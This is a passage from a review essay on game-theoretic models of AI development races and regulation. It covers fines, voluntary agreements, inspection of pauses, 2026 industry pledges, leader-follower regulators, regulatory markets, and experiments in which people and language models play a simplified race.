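An outside body that can impose penalties makes promises easier to keep. In the running example with *c* at 1, a fine of more than 0.6 for accelerating removes the profit from breaking an agreement that the other country keeps. A country that fears the other will break the agreement may still accelerate, because accelerating gains it 1.6 before the fine when its rival also accelerates. A fine of 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a country holds back if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will. Only a fine above 1.6 would make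 restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

A regulator could impose such a fine on everyone or only on those who had promised to be safe. Han's group compares these approaches in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using an evolutionary model of a race for supremacy in an area of technology. Punishing every developer that takes risks can leave society worse off, because in some of these races fast development is worth the risk. The paper proposes letting developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and punishing only those who join and then break it. In the short races it studies, this leads to good outcomes for society in every scenario, whether other developers or an institution do the punishing.

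The advantage of the voluntary approach is that a regulator doesn't need to know in advance whether a particular race is too dangerous. If joint restraint would make developers better off, they have a reason to sign an agreement. Having it take effect only once everyone has signed also protects each developer from being the only one to slow down. In the running example, each country would get 6 under an enforced agreement and 5 without it, so both would sign.

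A voluntary agreement works only as far as developers' interests match everyone else's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing a hazard of 0.05 would rather race and would refuse to sign, however large the losses to the public. The agreement also needs somebody who will impose the penalty. A government can penalize the labs it regulates, but two rival governments have no authority above them.

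### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Without an enforcer, a leading state might pay a lagging one to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that cash is poorly suited to this. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to compete. The laggard can foresee this and won't agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing.

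They propose that the leader compensate the laggard with knowledge instead. In their model, two states do research that may produce a discovery in each period, and any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

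The gap between the leading state and the laggard stays constant, so the laggard can always resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing its technology. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

The size of the gap determines whether both states will agree. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two discoveries, both prefer the deal. When it is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its technology because the laggard poses too little threat. This pattern appears when the benefits of ordinary AI progress are moderately high and winning matters a great deal. If those benefits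 are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway. If they are very large, the two states won't agree at any gap.

Stafford and Trager draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. In their draft, they credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to renounce nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that some scholars think the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

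That last worry is more serious for AI. A state can run a nuclear power station without coming much closer to a bomb, but in this model the shared discoveries are steps towards transformative AI. They have to be, because the leader keeps its promise only while the laggard can return to the race. The deal also restrains only the laggard. The leader continues its research at the same pace, so someone who thinks the leader's programme is too dangerous would need a different agreement.

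Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would take full account of the danger it added. In his calibration, labs acting selfishly under these conditions would cut their research to 0.06 percent of their compute, the same share they would choose if they decided jointly.

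Publication on this scale would remove the reward for cheating, so nobody would need to threaten a race. But this would work only if labs published everything immediately. A lab that delayed publication would keep a head start for the length of the delay, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read everything, which Gan leaves out of the calculation.

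### How long inspectors can keep a pause stable

Most proposals for an agreement between states rely on inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause capability research for 36 months, with the follower six months behind the leader. Both continue their safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

Growth in compute makes the pause harder to maintain. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. If it waited two years, it would have far more compute and would need only 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout, but the leader has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

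Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 unless inspectors catch it in time, in which case its rival restarts and both get 1. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. At that chance, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the payoff when both comply.

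When inspectors have less time, they have to work harder to have the same chance of success. A country will give up at most 1.5 in payoff for this, which is how much more it gets from compliance than from a race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
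| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for them. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of the pause. If they cost twice as much, it never starts. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme makes the agreement end earlier, in month 14.8. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, compliance becomes more valuable and it lasts until month 25.5.

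When countries are more evenly matched, the follower can catch up sooner. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the two countries could not sustain a pause unless inspection became cheaper. A pause may therefore be easiest to agree on while one country has a clear lead, although that country may then see the least need for it.

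In this model, the minimum level of inspection needed for deterrence still lets a country that cheats anyway succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection, at a cost of about 5.2 per country. A government worried about an irrational or badly informed rival would find the minimum level far too low.

The threat to restart also has to be believable, and extreme danger can undermine it. With the payoffs above, a leader that discovers cheating gets 1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the scenario behind his model, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower overtake it than join the race, and because the follower knows this, no amount of inspection deters it from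 cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't have this problem when the danger is high, because neither wants to get ahead.

The months deserve little weight, because Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium, as in most of these models. A more basic problem is that he treats the follower overtaking the leader's frozen systems as decisive. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the scheduled restart. If only reaching that level first mattered, cheating would gain the follower nothing and the clock would not matter.

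The explanation for why the window shrinks is more convincing than the estimate of its length. If compute keeps growing during a pause, secret progress gets faster, so inspection that was sufficient at first will eventually be too weak. By the same reasoning, if the countries also agreed to stop adding compute, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted.

Such a limit would need checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys methods for doing this, including tracking chips, inspecting sites and controlling exports. It considers only their technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems would add to the cost of inspection, and in Gan's example doubling that cost rules out an agreement. Gan also does not count the risk that inspections expose secrets a rival could exploit.

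*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and notes that the methods it discusses may not catch smaller projects. A country that learned to make progress with fewer chips would therefore be harder to catch than Gan assumes.

### The promises of 2026

Several labs made or withdrew promises of restraint in 2026, and game-theoretic models help show which of those promises could change a rival's behaviour. In February, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing powerful AI. In the game-theoretic models, a pledge by one lab is the least credible kind, because nobody punishes the lab for breaking it and, if rivals do not slow down in return, the lab bears most of the burden while removing only part of the danger.

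In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to pace the frontier. Rival lab heads backed the call, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. A lab leader gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown, and one who planned to race would also want the others to slow down. Such statements could still matter if the danger is in the middle range, where labs will pace if they expect one another to, but they would change nothing if the danger is lower.

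Anthropic and OpenAI also made matching pledges to admit embedded evaluators. These pledges are more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's terms because they could help a rival learn sooner that a lab has sped up, but only if the evaluators told the rival or someone who could act on its behalf. An evaluator who reports only to the lab's management may make the lab safer without making its promises more credible.

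Some labs paused parts of their training during the year after incidents involving their models. A selfish lab would pause without any agreement if it thought its systems might harm the lab itself. These pauses show that labs will stop when they see an immediate danger to themselves, but are weaker evidence that they would keep to a joint pause while a rival could profit from breaking it.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

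Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Better safety work could even encourage labs to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk in his main scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. But racing labs would raise the share of their compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

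He also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, but this depends on his assumption that each lab chooses its research share once and cannot change it, so none can respond when another cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and they can sustain a common pace without penalties if the danger is great enough and they can see one another's actions. The accord's lack of penalties may therefore matter less than its lack of a speed limit, since labs cannot punish one another for exceeding a pace they never agreed on. Even if they did agree on one, a lab could exceed it for some time before its rivals found out, because the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

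## What happens when a regulator is added as a player

The fines discussed so far take effect automatically whenever a country or a lab breaks a rule. Once the regulator is a player, a model also has to specify what the regulator wants, what it knows about the labs and what it can make them do. In most such models, the regulator sets a rule first, and the labs then respond in whatever way suits them best. The regulator works out those responses in advance and chooses its rule accordingly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the regulator as the leader and the labs as followers.

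### The advantage of moving first

Suppose a lab saves 2 by skipping a safety test. If an inspector comes, the lab has to run the test after all and pay a fine of 8. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and a skipped test that nobody notices costs it 5.

If the regulator and the lab choose at the same time, the lab cannot always comply in equilibrium, because the regulator would then stop inspecting and the lab would start skipping tests. Instead, the regulator inspects 20 percent of the time and the lab skips the test 20 percent of the time, which gives the regulator an expected loss of 1.

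The regulator does better if it announces its inspection rate first and sticks to it. At 20 percent, the lab's expected saving from skipping the test (80 percent of 2) equals the expected fine (20 percent of 8), so at any higher rate the lab always runs the test. A rate just above 20 percent cuts the regulator's loss from 1 to just over 0.2, although the regulator inspects only slightly more often than before.

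This advantage disappears if the lab doubts that the regulator will keep its word, which it may because inspecting a compliant lab wastes money. The regulator also has to know what the lab stands to gain. If skipping the test actually saves the lab 3, the regulator has to inspect more than 27 percent of the time. At 21 percent, it would deter nothing and lose about 4.2. Inspecting too often is a much smaller mistake, since at 30 percent the regulator would lose only 0.3.

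Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, apply the leader-follower form to AI in general terms. Their firms want to earn as much as possible from AI, and their regulator wants to limit the risks while still encouraging innovation. The regulator, as leader, must know a firm's objective well enough to calculate its best reply, yet Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that policymakers struggle to keep up with the frontier and cannot manage what they do not understand. They also assume that a firm with two equally good replies picks the one the regulator prefers, which in the example would let the regulator inspect at exactly 20 percent.

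In this framework, either the regulator or the firm can move first. One arrangement is meant for civil uses of AI and the other for safety-critical and military uses. A firm that moved first might, for instance, release a product so widely that the regulator would find it too costly to withdraw.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A regulator also has to decide which company to regulate, because many AI products involve two. One company trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, call these companies the generalist and the specialist. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, and the companies agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist then invests in the model's safety and performance. The specialist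 either improves the model further or withdraws, in which case neither company earns anything.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25, because any further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

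Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies already reach. If the generalist then invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself or withdraw. Supplying it costs 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so the specialist stays. The generalist saves its entire cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it invests nothing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

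Laufer and colleagues use the same costs and floor, but let the companies bargain over the split. The split that maximises their combined payoff gives the generalist 88 percent of the revenue. The generalist then invests 0.245, final safety is again 0.49, and the specialist makes no profit. They prove that for any fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, there is a floor just below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe.

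A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the generalist gains by investing nothing whenever the specialist's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, and final safety then falls to that floor. A floor of 0.38 therefore cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because by investing nothing the generalist would lose more in revenue than it saved in costs.

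The table compares this with other rules, again with an equal split.

| Safety floor | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist: 0.5; specialist: 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

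A strict floor on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as floors on both companies, so a regulator that cared only about safety would have no reason to prefer either rule. But when only the specialist faces a floor, the generalist takes all the gain by investing just enough to stop the specialist from walking away. With floors on both, each company does better than it would without regulation. The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would profit from cutting back once the generalist had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

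Adding performance to the model does not remove the backfiring effect. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game with different floors and revenue splits. Safety fell when the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level and the generalist's was much lower or absent. In an example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a lower floor for the generalist prevented this.

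The regulator in this model makes no choices, since Laufer and colleagues set the floors themselves and compare the results. A regulator with foresight would avoid any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, but it would need to know the companies' costs and how they share revenue to find that range. A regulator without that knowledge might well make the mistake of writing current practice into law with a small allowance. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and customers who pay for safety. Neither assumption is reliable for harms that are hard to detect or that fall on people who are not customers.

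### Short races and long races

The companies in Laufer and colleagues' model work on the same product, whereas Han's group models rival developers and asks when a regulator would have anything to correct. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the group's model of safe and unsafe developers, which they published the following year as *To Regulate or Not*. In this model, a disaster destroys the gains of the developer that caused it.

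In a short race, the prize for finishing first is worth far more than anything earned along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round a safe developer needs to reach it, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers are equally likely to win, so each gets an average of 50 a round. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and, if there is no disaster, gets 150 a round because it collects the same prize in less time. The table leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way.

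| Chance of disaster | Each, if both are safe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each, if both are unsafe | Which spreads? | Which is better for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe | Safe |

A strategy spreads if it does better than the other in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a safe developer in that population has an average payoff of 25, because it gets nothing against an unsafe rival. An unsafe developer averages about 56, so unsafe development spreads.

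For any speed advantage *s*, safe work is better for the developers as a group when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads without regulation only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and regulation could help between them. Below 33 percent, forcing everyone to work safely would lower developers' average payoff, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Adding more teams widens the range in which regulation could help, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

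In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize. Developers can keep one another in check by starting safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round. This works even if outsiders rarely detect unsafe work. In simulations with a 75 percent chance of disaster, unsafe developers make up 81 percent of the population in a short race, but only 13 to 20 percent in two long ones. Copying does not help in a short race because an unsafe rival soon gains a lead that a safe developer cannot close. Han and colleagues add that publicity about the imminent arrival of AGI could make developers less careful by leading them to treat a long race as a short one.

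The group then studied sanctions and rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). According to Han's overview, sanctioning all unsafe work helps between the two thresholds but suppresses beneficial innovation below the lower one.

In this example, much depends on the size of the penalty. A fine of 40 a round for unsafe work would make safe work spread when the chance of disaster is 50 or 70 percent, but would leave developers free to take the 20 percent risk. A fine of 70 would stop them from taking that risk too, and each would get 50 instead of 60. To choose between these fines, a regulator would have to know what the prize was worth, but not how likely a disaster was.

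### Imitation in place of foresight

In these models, developers copy whoever is doing well, whereas frontier labs employ people to think several moves ahead. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use this evolutionary method in *Both Eyes Open* and acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation. They mention the competition to build large language models as a case where this may matter.

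The objection makes no difference at a 20 or 50 percent chance of disaster, because unsafe work is the best reply to anything a rival does, and even a lab with perfect foresight would choose it. At 70 percent, however, an unsafe developer gets 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would get by being safe. This is a coordination game in which two labs that trusted each other could both work safely, but imitation still leads to unsafe work. Under the evolutionary model, sanctions therefore appear necessary in some cases where an agreement without penalties might be enough.

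Bova and colleagues defend the method as a first approximation. Companies do not know what a new technology will be worth, and regulators do not know how hard it will be to evaluate, so both may experiment and copy what works. Companies also apply AI in many fields and can carry lessons from one to another. And imitation does not require players to start with correct beliefs about one another. But Bova and colleagues simulate 50 companies and 50 regulators, and their defence is much stronger for a market with many companies and products than for a handful of labs racing to build one system.

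### Regulators who have to be paid to look

Bova and colleagues extend the race model to "regulatory markets", which Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators, who compete for their business. This competition is meant to produce better ways of detecting unsafe work. But detection is expensive, and a private regulator will pay for it only if doing so earns more than it costs.

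In the model, a high-quality regulator detects unsafe work 60 percent of the time and has costs 1 higher than a low-quality one, which detects nothing. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have, but the government cannot, so it has to base its payments on what it learns later. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. At intermediate levels of risk, companies work safely under a high-quality regulator and unsafely under a low-quality one.

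Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying regulators. A bounty rewards them only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays them by default, and the government takes the money back if they miss unsafe work. The table gives a regulator's payoff under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
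|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator deters the unsafe behaviour it must find to be paid. A larger bounty would not solve this. With a bounty of 2, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.2 while companies were still unsafe, but would lose 1 once they responded by becoming safe. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and companies behave as if there were no regulation.

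Vigilant incentives reward a regulator for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. If companies respond to quality, a high-quality regulator gets 0.2 and a low-quality one gets nothing, so a regulator gains from investing in detection whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

Bova and colleagues get the same answer for the bounty whether players imitate one another or reason ahead, which is a good reason to trust it. For vigilant incentives, the two methods give different answers. If regulators reason ahead, they all invest in detection at the intermediate levels of risk. If they imitate one another, some don't invest, because companies sometimes drift into working safely whatever their regulator does. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so investment falls and unsafe work returns.

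A government agency with the same 60 percent detection rate would eliminate unsafe work at intermediate levels of risk. Bova and colleagues still prefer a market of private regulators, because the agency would also punish companies in cases where risk-taking is worthwhile in the model. Private regulators mostly stop investing in those cases, since they cannot deter the companies and would usually lose their payment. But if the payment were above about 2.8, a high-quality regulator would profit even if every company was unsafe, so it would keep investing and the over-regulation would return.

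The scheme also needs a government that can find out what the private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept this and describe regulatory markets as a complement to government monitoring. But a government that cannot monitor frontier AI well would not know when to take its money back, so low-quality regulators would keep their payments.

### What the regulator is trying to achieve

The models disagree about what counts as a good result.

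| Model | Who sets the rule? | What counts as a good result? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A regulator | Less risk and continued innovation |
| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody in the game | Safety, performance and both companies' payoffs |
| *To Regulate or Not* | Nobody in the game | A higher average payoff for developers |
| Bova and colleagues | A government that pays private regulators | A higher total payoff for AI companies |

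The warnings about over-regulation come from the last two models, whose basic versions count only what happens to the developers. Bova and colleagues give an illustration in which language models carry about a 50 percent risk of disaster and companies work four times as fast if they ignore safety. By the formula above, safe work is better for the developers as a group only if the risk is above 75 percent. In the model, a 50 percent risk is therefore worth taking, and regulation would mostly do harm.

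That conclusion changes once the regulator also counts harm to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues add this harm to their model, companies behave exactly as before because they do not bear it. But regulation does much more good, and if the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. Larger payments to regulators and higher detection rates become justified.

The earlier race example shows the same reversal. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers get 120 between them and two safe ones get 100, so a fine of 70 that makes both work safely lowers their combined payoff by 20. A regulator that counts only developers' payoffs would call this over-regulation. A regulator that also counts harm to everyone else would favor the fine if unsafe work caused others an expected loss of more than 20. If it also counted customers' gains from getting the technology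 sooner, that loss would have to be larger to justify the fine.

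## Whether people play these games as the models predict

A fine or an agreement has the effect a model predicts only if the players respond as the model assumes. This is hard to check because nobody can rerun a real race to build advanced AI with a larger fine or a more trusting rival. Researchers have instead paid people to play a simplified race, asked people with some expertise to act as governments and labs, and given language models the same choices.

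In each study, the researchers decide how much winning is worth. The results can show whether players reason as the models assume and whether different players respond alike to the same incentives, but not how much a real government or lab wants to come first. They therefore can't settle whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

### Paid participants in a two-player race

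Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played one race against another, both acting as companies developing a technology. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

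Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two unsafe players got 2 points each, and two safe players got 1 each. If one chose unsafe development and the other safe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

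The theory considers four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, open safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open unsafe and then copy. When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, players in equilibrium make the unsafe move in every round. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to open safe and then copy.

That strategy works at 90 percent because the loser of the race ends up with more points on average than the winner. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who opens safe falls half a step behind and stays there. In a nine-round race, the average length, this player collects 16.6 points and keeps them. The rival collects 118.4 but keeps them only 10 percent of the time, for an average of 11.8. Playing safe in every round is never an equilibrium strategy, because a rival can win by making one unsafe move and then playing safe. Even at the 90 percent level,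 that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback in a nine-round race.

An evolutionary version, in which players imitate whoever does well, predicts the same shift. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives its predicted rates of unsafe play, and the table compares them with what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Payoff to each if both are always safe | Payoff to each if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed unsafe choices |
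|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no detectable difference. This increase in risk cuts an always-unsafe winner's chance of keeping the prize from 40 to 10 percent, and a regulator who trusted the theory would have expected it to end nearly all unsafe play.

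Participants were somewhat less safe at 10 percent, but this comparison is weaker. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results and recruited the groups at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

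The theory's predictions were poor even though the researchers had adjusted the model after seeing the data. They included the strategy of opening unsafe and then copying because they had seen many participants do something like it. To bring the evolutionary version close to the data, they also had to make imitation much weaker. A player in the main version is practically certain to copy someone who earns 50 points more, but in the version that fits best the chance is 62 percent, and players also switch strategy at random more often. That much noise pushes the prediction towards an even mix of the four strategies at every risk level, so the fit is weak evidence that people respond to the payoffs.

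One possible explanation is that these participants played only once, so they lacked the practice that Osborne's justification for equilibrium relies on. The leaders of a real AI race would be just as inexperienced, although they would have advisers, more time and far more than £2 at stake.

Participants may also have cared about something other than points. At 60 percent, each player earns more than twice as much when both are safe as when both are unsafe, so someone who cared about the other player's earnings would have a reason to be safe that the theory leaves out. Someone might also avoid an option because it is called "unsafe". The experimenters controlled the money but not how participants valued it, so the results can't separate mistaken reasoning from different preferences. They did measure participants' attitudes to risk, by having them choose among six gambles before the race,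 but these attitudes did not predict who would be unsafe.

The experiment also leaves out the shared harm of a catastrophe. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk and won, whereas in the RAND model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster hurts both players. The results therefore don't show whether people would hold back if a disaster would hurt them even when they lost the race.

### Whether participants answered their rival's moves

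In repeated games, threats can sustain restraint only if players respond to what their rivals do. The participants seem to have responded to their rivals. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

This result is less solid than it looks, partly because Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analysis in advance. Their planned regression allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout the race. The estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large there as in the comparable unplanned regression, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

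The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is even weaker. Participants who were behind took more risks if both players had been safe in the previous round, but that result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). If the participant had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a hostile laggard will gamble has not yet been tested well.

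### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for the human participants. The next table gives the rates by risk level for the five models with a full breakdown.

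| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Human participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, but the change was gradual and much smaller than the theory predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the human participants but quite different sequences of moves, so a similar average is little evidence that a model plays as people do.

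Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted switch. It played unsafe in nearly every decision at the 10 percent level and in almost none at 90 percent. Its rate of unsafe play averaged 33 percent across all three levels, which implies that it also played mostly safe at 60 percent, where the theory predicts unsafe play.

That choice may not be a mistake. Suppose players could only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. At the 60 percent level, two safe players would get 59 each, and one who chose unsafe development instead would get 48.6. Joint safety and joint unsafe play would then both be equilibria, as in a coordination game. Joint safety breaks down only when a player can make one unsafe move and then return to safe play. The prediction at 60 percent therefore depends on which strategies the modeller allows, as well as on the payoffs.

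The human participants varied much more than any one language model. At each risk level, some were almost always safe and others almost always unsafe. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of players' moves and positions. It found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. Three groups covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Opus 5's. This variation among people is a problem for models in which everyone with the same payoffs behaves alike. In such a mixed population, a regulator's penalty could change some players' behaviour but not others', whereas the theory predicts a single threshold.

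The language models' choices are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison. A model that nearly always chooses the safe option may do so because it has calculated the risks, or because it tends to pick whatever option is labeled "safe".

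The choices also depend heavily on the prompt. In one test, the researchers varied the description of the executive each model represented, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B was never unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but was unsafe up to about a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story. An experimenter could therefore get almost any rate of unsafe play by rewording the prompt. These simulations can show how much a prediction depends on the type of player, but they are poor evidence of how people would act.

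Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results are very weak evidence on whether more labs mean more danger, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

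### Role-play with governments and labs

Role-play allows moves that a two-button experiment does not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. The sessions ran between September 2020 and July 2024, and most had 8 to 12 players. In each turn, a team could take two policy actions of its own design and divide its research effort among AI projects, in secret if it wished. A facilitator decided what happened, often with the help of dice.

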